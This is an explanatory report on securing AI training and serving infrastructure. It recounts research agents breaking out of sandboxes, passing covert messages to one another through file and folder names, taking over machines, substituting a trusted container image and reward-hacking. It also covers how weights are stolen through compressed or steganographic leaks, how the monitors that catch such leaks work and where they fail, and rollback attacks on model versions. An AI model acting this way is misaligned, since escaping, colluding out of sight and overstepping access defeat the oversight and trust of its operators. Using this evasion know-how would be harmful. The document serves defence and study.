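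*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the investigation. The investigation recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of the evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring software uses a language model to pick out serious alerts. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. They instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI didn't detect unusual activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It connected the two cases the next day, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found in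 the agents' files.

Hugging Face closed both routes through which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. JFrog repaired Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that list eight flaws and credit OpenAI with finding them.

The case led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that Anthropic found three Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, using methods as basic as guessing weak passwords.

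### Agents that look for a way out during training

Reinforcement learning for coding agents runs huge numbers of programs that no person has read. These programs run in containers close to valuable GPUs and sometimes to internal networks, so a company has to consider attacks that start inside the containers.

Alibaba's *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a security incident during the training of ROME, an agent that writes code and runs commands. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the rollout records. The traffic coincided with rollouts in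 which ROME was calling tools and running code.

In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside the network to an outside address. Firewalls often block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside, so a tunnel like this can give an outsider a way in. The agent had also used GPUs intended for training to mine cryptocurrency, and neither action was requested in any task.

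Alibaba attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which an agent may try actions that nobody anticipated. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since mining does not help solve a coding task and the researchers ran no experiment to isolate the cause. They responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. The firewall was the more important safeguard because it recorded the traffic independently of the agent and its container.

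OpenAI has published stronger evidence of how such behaviour can grow during training. In May 2026, it was training new research models, including the one that later led the intrusion into Hugging Face. Some of the training tasks were impossible by mistake. One required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but it left a file behind in Artifactory.

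On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI had given all the sandboxes the same Artifactory login, with both read and write access, so the agents could do this without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, agents had exchanged enough information to reach the internet through Artifactory.

Training rewarded some of these methods. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library that it could test but not see. It reached the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run.

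Staff saw several warning signs before July. One team noticed the notes and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the known flaw. The agents then found another flaw and started leaving messages in folder names instead of files.

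These agents worked without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. In OpenAI's early experiments, adding the instructions and software from its public products made attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. But training environments often lack those safeguards too, and the new behaviour first appeared there.

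### Why write access to a weight bucket amounts to control of the model

Companies that send weights through cloud storage also need to protect the storage bucket, which is an update interface. Rollout servers load whatever version appears newest in the bucket, so anyone who can write to it can choose the model those servers run without breaking into a GPU machine.

A small change can be enough. The model computes each token's probability from a score. If altered weights add 5 to one token's score, they multiply its odds by e⁵, or about 148, so a token that had a 0.1% chance of appearing now has a chance of about 13%. An attacker could train a copy of the model to behave badly in certain situations and upload the difference in weights as an ordinary delta. It would have the right format, and checksums alone would not stop it.

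Altered weights can also affect the training server, because rollout servers that use them generate altered rollouts, which the training server then trains on. Comparing the recorded probabilities with the training server's own calculations might reveal the change, but small mismatches are normal. If the bucket holds pickle files, write access could let the attacker run code on every machine that loads them.

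OpenAI's agents tried something very similar with container images, the packaged files that a sandbox starts from. They used a flaw to make Artifactory store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image would then have received the agents' image and run their code. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any machine had loaded the substituted image. A rollout server that fetches the "latest" weights from a bucket also relies on a name to get the right file.

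Permissions can limit this risk. Only the training server's upload process should be able to write to the bucket, and rollout servers should only be able to read from it. The storage system can also refuse to overwrite existing files, so that an intruder can't alter a version that has already passed its tests. For a public service, the permission to upload a version should be separate from the permission to release it. Signatures help if the signing key is stored outside the bucket, but an old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could bring back a withdrawn model unless servers refuse unexpected older versions.

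### Defences that follow from these cases

The evidence most clearly supports separating networks. At Hugging Face, the main production database accepted connections only through private links and from listed addresses, and the agents failed to reach it even with stolen credentials. But they got past other network barriers by stealing credentials for the company's private network and adding their own machine to it. A barrier between training and serving is therefore much weaker if the same credentials work on both sides, so each side needs its own accounts.

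An allow-list proxy also has to restrict what it does with permitted requests. Artifactory was supposed to give sandboxes a narrow, controlled connection to the outside, but it could fetch new material from the internet, and the agents used that ability to get general internet access. It is safer to copy approved packages into an internal store in advance and give that store no internet connection. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and now allows its riskiest workloads only a cached internet service, and only where their tasks require it.

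A one-way data path would have made the agents' message board much harder to build. Sandboxes need to read packages and send out results, but they don't need to read one another's results. If the package store is read-only and results go into a buffer that sandboxes cannot read, agents cannot leave messages for one another in either place. The restriction has to cover file names and folders as well as contents, as the messages in July showed. The same rule suits the link between rollout servers and the training server, which should accept rollouts as plain text and numbers, never as pickle files.

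*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, an advisory from Singapore's regulator IMDA, recommends running data-processing jobs in short-lived, isolated sandboxes. Replacing sandboxes often makes it harder for an intruder to stay, because each new one starts from a clean copy. It would not have prevented the first theft at Hugging Face, because a dataset exposed the server's secrets three minutes after its upload, when even a sandbox limited to ten minutes would still have been running.

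It matters more that the worker holds nothing worth stealing. IMDA advises companies to keep long-lived secrets in a dedicated system and give each worker a temporary token with few permissions. For example, a program that shows the first rows of a dataset needs little access beyond reading that dataset.

Temporary tokens offer much less protection if an intruder gets the signing key that creates them. The agents used stolen signing material to forge a token for Hugging Face and download a private file. At OpenAI, agents in a later test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. After a break-in, the company therefore has to replace the signing keys as well as the stolen tokens, and search shared storage for leftover copies of the keys.

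Monitoring needs someone with the authority to act on its alerts. The June alert at OpenAI identified the right test two weeks before the intrusion, but the test continued. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also uses other models to check agents' reasoning and actions, and says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this case. A future agent may use different methods or write down less of its reasoning.

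## How weights are protected from theft in training and in service

The broadcast flaw in SGLang let a stranger tell a serving machine to send out its whole model. Most thieves would have to work harder, first breaking into a machine that holds the weights and then getting a very large file out unnoticed. (Copying a model by training another one on its answers is a separate problem, because it needs no access to the weights.)

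### What a thief could find on each side

A training cluster holds more worth stealing than a deployed service does. Besides the current weights, it has the optimiser's averages, training data, code and often models that the company has not released. Even an unfinished checkpoint is worth stealing, because a thief with enough computing power could continue the training. But these secrets are usually stored in a few places, and the cluster sends data to a short list of known addresses.

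A serving fleet holds fewer kinds of secrets than a training cluster but many more copies of the finished weights, some on rented machines that another company's staff can physically reach. It also has to send answers to outside users, so its operator can't close all outbound connections.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the US research institute RAND, advises developers to isolate training environments, give people only the access their jobs require, and watch for unusual changes in the training loss, which may indicate poisoning. To protect the weights, RAND recommends encrypting them in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, protecting backups, and maintaining a central inventory of models in production. Encryption in storage and in transit doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the GPU needs decrypted weights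 to compute an answer.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. A model of 1 terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits, so the minimum time to send it out is easy to calculate:

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits/s | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit/s | 93 days |

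Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expects to eventually set the limits so low that it would probably catch a thief before the transfer finished, even if the thief had already taken over much of its network. To set the limits, its staff also had to find out what data was leaving the network.

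A public service can't set a very low limit on outgoing data. If it generates a trillion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 TB of legitimate text a day, an average of 370 megabits a second. A thief who replaced all of that text with weights could take a 1 TB model in six hours without exceeding the limit. A thief who replaced only 1% of it would need 25 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes ways to compress text, which generally shrinks much more than weights do. A company could therefore compress its answers and lower the limit. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the six hours would become 60. The paper also proposes putting a weaker model between users and the most capable model. The weaker model would write the full answers and send the stronger one questions that can be answered in a few bits, so the stronger model's servers would need very little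 bandwidth.

Thieves can also compress weights, and they can accept damage that they can repair later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced small groups of weights with entries from a shared list of common patterns, then repaired the model with further training. This shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight, and the model lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data.

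The paper estimates that model weights could be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100. It also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink by a factor of 160, but that estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and the researchers did not repair and test that model.

They estimate the number of days a theft would take roughly like this:

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

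M is the model's size, c the compression factor, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company notices the theft with probability *p* on any given day, the thief escapes notice for all T days of the theft with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft lasting 200 days succeeds 13% of the time. Compressing the model 16 times shortens the theft to 12.5 days and raises the success rate to 88%.

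Brown and colleagues tested several defences and preferred forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that help a company trace a stolen copy. Watermarks are cheap but help only after the theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls a serving machine can hide weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. When two next words are about equally likely, the intruder could have the machine choose one to represent a 0 and the other to represent a 1. The answer would still read normally, and someone using an outside account could receive it and decode the bits.

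*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit weight theft. An inference engine's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. In one common method, the engine uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same weights, text and seed can repeat the choice.

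The check has three steps:

1. The server that handles users' requests logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample and recalculates the choices with a trusted copy of the model. It already has the whole answer, so it can check every token in a single forward pass.
3. Security staff investigate large differences.

Rounding normally causes small differences. If two tokens have totals of 2.31 and 2.30 and a third has 0.90, a rounding error could swap the first two but could hardly make the third the highest. The researchers estimate that about 2% of tokens are close enough for rounding to change the result, and a careful thief would have to hide data in those.

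On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel available, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model with a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that generates a trillion tokens a day.

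The protection weakens as traffic grows. With 4 TB of traffic a day, hiding data in 0.5% of it would let a thief take 20 GB a day. A 1 TB model would then take 50 days to steal, or about three if the thief first compressed it to a sixteenth of its size. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can also choose prompts that double the hidden capacity, which would halve both times. These are worst cases, because they assume that the thief controls every serving machine and receives every answer. With 1% of the machines, stealing the compressed model would take about ten months instead of three days.

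The method also assumes that the thief can't get the weights out another way, such as by varying the timing of answers, and that the logs and verification server are secure. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be protected.

### Detecting slow leaks

A patient thief can leave too little evidence in any one answer to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first measured how often the output of honest servers differs from the replay. On four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would therefore be useless.

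Their monitor looks for mismatches where the expected token had a clear lead, since rounding rarely explains those. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of the fraction of honest answers that contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If 10% of honest answers look suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic does not raise the score on average. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it to 915, well above the alarm level of 200. The real monitor averages seven scores, each with a different definition of a clear lead, and adjusts λ as it runs.

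The monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, so a company that releases a new model every few hours might have to recalibrate constantly.

In all 1,000 simulated streams, the monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms on honest traffic. The researchers also tested the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. It caught none of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The test was harsh because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens.

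A thief who knows the seed can restrict hidden data to near-ties, which makes it much harder to detect. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every stream of 250 answers. At a trillion tokens a day, a thief could take 3.8 GB daily and a 1 TB model in about 260 days, or 16 with compression. Longer monitoring might catch such a leak. But a thief could leak a 256-bit encryption key in only about 8,400 tokens at this rate, so the check offers little protection for small secrets.

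Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service came from a particular set of weights. The company also began signing its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

Checking answers can reveal a theft after an intruder has reached the weights. Confidential computing tries to keep the weights out of reach by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company can deliver weights to such an area:

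1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. When a serving machine starts, its hardware calculates fingerprints of the startup process, operating system and inference software.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints. The signed document is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
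5. If they match, it releases the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights.

If an intruder changes the inference software, the software's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. This can protect weights from a cloud company's administrators and from other programs on the same machine. The GPU must either have its own protected area or connect securely to the one on the main processor.

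The company still has to trust the hardware, because someone who obtained the hardware's signing key could forge an attestation and receive the weights. It must also trust the software it approved, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. An approved copy of SGLang with the broadcast flaw could still send the weights to a stranger. A thief could also bypass these protections by copying the weights from an unprotected backup.

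Jain and colleagues estimate that this protection increases delay by roughly 10% to 20%. They also describe two gaps. First, current Nvidia hardware keeps the weights unencrypted in GPU memory behind access controls, so someone who probes the chip or bypasses its firmware may be able to read them. Second, connections are protected only within a group of linked GPUs, which is at most one rack, and if a model is spread across several machines, a single unsupported machine breaks the protection.

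Many designs do not try to stop physical attacks. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) excludes them, as is common, along with compromised suppliers and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. A company that rents machines has good reason to worry about all of these, so it should check what the provider's guarantee covers.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

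CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, is for cases where someone reads a GPU's memory or its connection to the main processor from outside the serving software. Inference engines normally store each matrix in one long stretch of memory, with the layers in order, so a thief can reassemble a raw copy fairly easily. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
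- It scatters 2 MB pieces of each matrix around the GPU's memory and can move them again later.
- It sends harmless extra traffic over the connection to the GPU, leaving less capacity for a thief.

The inference engine has a map of the pieces and uses the model as before.

In a test on an ordinary system, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 MB in that time. The attack tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answer, and the 32 pieces in a 64 MB section can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

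A more sophisticated thief might not need to try them all, because pieces from the same matrix may have similar statistics. A thief with an older version of the model could also match each piece against it, since reinforcement learning leaves most 16-bit weights unchanged from one update to the next. The researchers tested neither approach, and they only simulated eavesdropping on the connection, using a small image classifier.

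CloakLM adds little overhead. Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and rearranging the pieces takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Rearranging them once every 1,500 forward passes did not measurably slow the service. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which helps only if someone notices the copying in time.

CloakLM's design assumes that the operating system, drivers and serving software are secure. An intruder who controls them can read the map, so CloakLM would not stop the thief that Rinberg and colleagues describe.

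### RAND's security levels and Anthropic's commitments

Companies often describe their security goals using five levels from a 2024 RAND report. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them by the attackers each level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
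| SL4 | Leading hacking organisations, including state-backed ones, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. The protected area must resist physical attacks, create and store the encryption key itself, and run only audited and signed code. The designs that do not cover physical attacks would not meet this standard.

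Anthropic's May 2025 controls, which it calls ASL-3, are meant to stop non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to the weights. Earlier plans in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also included temporary permissions and fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider working for a state. On rented machines, this exclusion may cover the cloud company's staff, who can reach the hardware without permission to read the weights.

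In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It says it cannot commit to the higher standard alone, partly because less careful competitors could then set the pace. In explaining the change, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that robust protection against the most capable states is not currently possible without help from national security agencies.

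In its May 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a target of July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements. It also considered it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams by early 2027, before that target date. Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but in a later update it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon.

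### Sending weights to outside clusters

Keeping weights in one well-guarded place conflicts with the cheaper practice of renting GPUs wherever they are available. Cursor, for example, sends the weights of its Composer 2 model to rollout clusters in the United States and Europe.

Sending deltas reduces what a thief can learn from the connection. A single delta contains about 1% to 2% of the weights, which are of little use without the version it updates. XOR masks reveal even less, because they don't include the weights' values. But a delta in PULSE's format holds actual weights, so a thief who records many of them collects more of the model. If every update changed a different random 1%, 500 deltas would reveal 99% of the weights. In practice it would take longer, because successive updates often change the same weights. If the company built on an open model, the starting version may be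 public, and a thief who recorded every delta from that version onward could rebuild the latest version exactly.

Deltas can also make egress limits harder to use. The average delta that Fireworks AI measured was 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model. Sending one every five minutes requires about 580 megabits a second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the whole model in a little over four hours. A limit on the training cluster's total traffic is therefore not enough, and the company should also restrict which addresses can receive data and apply a separate limit to full snapshots.

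Sending deltas protects the weights in transit, but the outside cluster still needs the complete model in memory, where an intruder could steal it. A company can reduce this risk by encrypting snapshots with a key that it releases only to attested machines. It can also block the rollout servers from sending data anywhere except to the training server, which a public service cannot do. An intruder could still hide weights in rollouts, but would then have to break into the training side to collect them.

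## How to prove that the model being served is the one that was trained

A company can keep its weights secret and still serve the wrong model, because an intruder may have replaced a file or an engineer may have loaded an old one. To prove that users are getting the model it trained, the company has to establish three things:

- The weights on the serving machines match a file that the company approved.
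- That file came from the stated training run.
- The run used the stated data and code.

Checking that weights match a file takes little compute and is well understood. It is much harder to show that the file came from a particular training run, and doing so usually depends on the company's own records.

### How a signature identifies a file

A checksum reveals a changed file only if the person checking has the correct checksum to compare against. A digital signature removes this weakness by using two related keys. The company signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

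RSA is a common signing method. In an example with small numbers, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If a file's hash (its checksum) is 5, the signer calculates 5⁷, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 14, as the signature. The person checking calculates 14³, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone changes the file so that its hash becomes 6, the signature no longer matches. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

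A model usually consists of many files. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard way to sign them all together, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They work at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the format, and the whole process has four steps:

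1. The signing tool calculates a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form for such statements, called in-toto, and signs it.
4. The recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. With Sigstore, the recipient has to name the account they expect, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. Otherwise an attacker could sign a fake model with their own account, and the signature would be valid.

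NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its serving software, NIM, compares checksums automatically, but customers have to check the signature separately, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Signing at upload is convenient, but it only protects a file from then on. If someone altered the weights between the training server and the upload, the site would sign the altered version.

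A signature also covers only one exact set of files. If a company converts a 16-bit checkpoint to 4 bits, the new file has a different hash and needs its own signature, along with a record of which checkpoint it came from. Checking a file on disk doesn't prevent someone who controls the machine from changing the weights after they load. Attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software a machine is running, makes that harder.

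### Signing deltas and refusing old versions

If a company sends out a full snapshot followed by deltas, it has to sign the order of the versions as well as the files. Suppose version 40 is a snapshot. Its signed record holds the version number and a hash of the complete weights. The record for version 41 then needs:

- the new version number and a hash of version 40's record
- a hash of the complete weights before the change
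- a hash of the delta file
- a hash of the complete weights after the change
- a signature covering all of these.

The server checks the signature, confirms that its current weights have the "before" hash, applies the delta and compares the hash of the result with the "after" hash. At least one of these checks would fail if a delta were altered or missing, or if the server started from the wrong version.

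The chain doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which an intruder brings back an old model whose signature is still valid. Suppose the company withdraws version 40 because users have found a way around its safety training, and replaces it with version 45. A server that checked only signatures would still load version 40 if an intruder presented it as the latest model.

A server can block malicious rollbacks to an older model by storing the highest version number it has accepted and rejecting anything lower. But companies sometimes need to roll back on purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. They can do so if they number releases separately from models. To withdraw version 45, the company signs a statement that release 46 uses the weights of version 40. The release number still goes up, and an intruder without the signing key can't produce such a statement.

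A newly started server has no earlier release number to compare against, and an intruder could hide new releases from a running server. The statement naming the current release should therefore expire. If it lasts an hour, a server that stops receiving new statements will detect within an hour that its information is out of date. The company has to sign these statements constantly, so it should sign them with a separate key that can't approve new weights.

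### Testing a model from the outside

A customer who uses a model through an API sees only the text it returns and can't hash its weights. Some sellers take advantage of this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers.

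They then tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the advertised model. When the researchers ran LLMmap on their own services, where they knew which model was answering, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so it would raise about one false alarm across 24 honest services. Some of the mismatches are still puzzling. At one reseller, the closest match for GPT-5-mini was the larger GPT-5, and that substitution would be unlikely to save the seller money.

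A correct match doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Honest providers make testing harder because they choose different settings. As *CertClaim* (2026) points out, existing tests compare a service with one standard setup, so an honest change of settings can look like a different model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. Their test runs each answer through the tester's own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising the answer is:

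z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here *s* is the surprise of each token, the negative logarithm of its probability. H is the expected surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. If an answer's total surprise is 115, the expected total is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, then *z* is 3.5.

Changing the settings tends to shift every answer in a batch, while substituting another model makes a few answers stand out. The test therefore adjusts one setting, the temperature (how randomly the model picks words), until the batch looks normal. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would explain.

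An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API fees, plus two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 ordinary, honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught a seller who advertised Qwen3.8-27B but secretly used another model for 10% of requests:

| Model secretly used | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
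| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a model from a different family but poor at detecting the previous release of the same model, which is what a rollback attack would restore. It also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits because the provider added its own system prompt, even though it disclosed this. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use the test on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

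A determined seller can also prepare a model to pass these tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the answers that fingerprinting programs look for. An outside test can therefore give a customer good reason to complain, but a pass is weak evidence that the seller is serving the promised model.

Testing works much better if the provider cooperates. If the provider shares the seeds behind the model's random choices, a checker can repeat those choices and detect a wrong setup using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, according to *DiFR* (2025). If the provider also sends fingerprints of the model's internal results, the checker can detect small differences in number format from a single token. A provider could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing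 the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that one such proof takes 803 seconds and proposes a lighter method that adds less than 1% to the provider's work.

### Recording and repeating a training run

A company can connect a file to a training run by keeping a build record. This is a signed list of everything that went into the model (the code version, dataset hashes, starting checkpoint, settings and random seeds), along with a hash of the finished weights. After a poisoning attack, the company needs this record to find its last clean checkpoint.

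But the company writes the record itself, so an outsider has to trust that it is true. The outsider could instead repeat the training and see whether the same weights come out. This test, called reproducible training, takes as much computation as the original run, and rounding can make the results differ slightly even when everyone is honest. Reinforcement learning with separate rollout servers is harder still to repeat, because the rollouts in each batch depend on which machines finished first, so the company would have to save the rollouts and their order.

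### Training Witnesses: replaying one step in a hundred

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid repeating the whole run by replaying a random sample of its steps. The trainer may be dishonest. A recording program runs beside the training software, and an outside verifier later checks its records. For each training step:

1. The recorder stores fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's averages and the batch of data.
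2. The trainer performs the update, and the recorder stores fingerprints of the result.
3. The recorder derives a random number from these records, which decides whether it will replay the step. The trainer can't predict the number before committing to the result.
4. If the recorder replays the step, it runs the declared code again from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. The recorder signs the record and links it to the previous one.

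The verifier then checks the signatures, the links, the replay results and whether the released weights match the final fingerprint. This doesn't require a GPU or reveal the training method. The verifier can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data, for example to find out whether a developer trained on questions from a public test.

In the experiments, the recorder replayed 1% of steps. If a trainer cheats in *k* steps and a replay always exposes the cheating, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 steps and 1% for 459. Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training text, and the system detected the changes almost every time when they altered as much text as other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model.

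For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A week of training would take up to about eight days and eight hours. The extra GPU time is expensive for a large run, but zero-knowledge proofs are far slower. One earlier system needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

The main weakness is in detecting cheating confined to very few steps, since a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time. The experiments spread the undeclared text evenly over the run, but one step of a large training run can process millions of tokens, enough to include all 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in earlier experiments. Concentrating them in one step might weaken the backdoor, but the experiments did not test this.

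The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results. To save time, the fingerprint covers a random summary of each weight matrix, and the recorder directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. Someone could in theory make a change that leaves the summary the same. If the change affected 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it in a given step would be 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model of 100 million weights this way, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. The evidence that the method protects against a clever attacker therefore comes more from tests with small models than from the proof.

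The method depends on several other assumptions:

- *The recorder is secure.* Part of it runs as deliberately obscured code on the trainer's own machine. A trainer who worked out how to imitate that code could forge the records.
- *The trainer gets one attempt.* The verifier has to count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a trainer could throw away a record that exposed cheating and start again.
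- *The verifier has the starting weights.* Any backdoor already in them will remain.

### Checking rollouts from strangers' machines

Replaying an update shows that the training server used certain rollouts, but not that the right model generated them. This mattered greatly for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developer, Prime Intellect, let anyone contribute a machine to generate rollouts. The company trusted only its own training cluster and the machines that checked the rollouts. Contributors earned rewards for valid work, so they had a reason to cut corners. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a check for each likely trick:

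| What a contributor might do | How the company checked |
|---|---|
| Run a smaller or altered model | Compared fingerprints of the model's internal results |
| Choose easy problems | Set the problems with a formula based on the machine's address and the training step |
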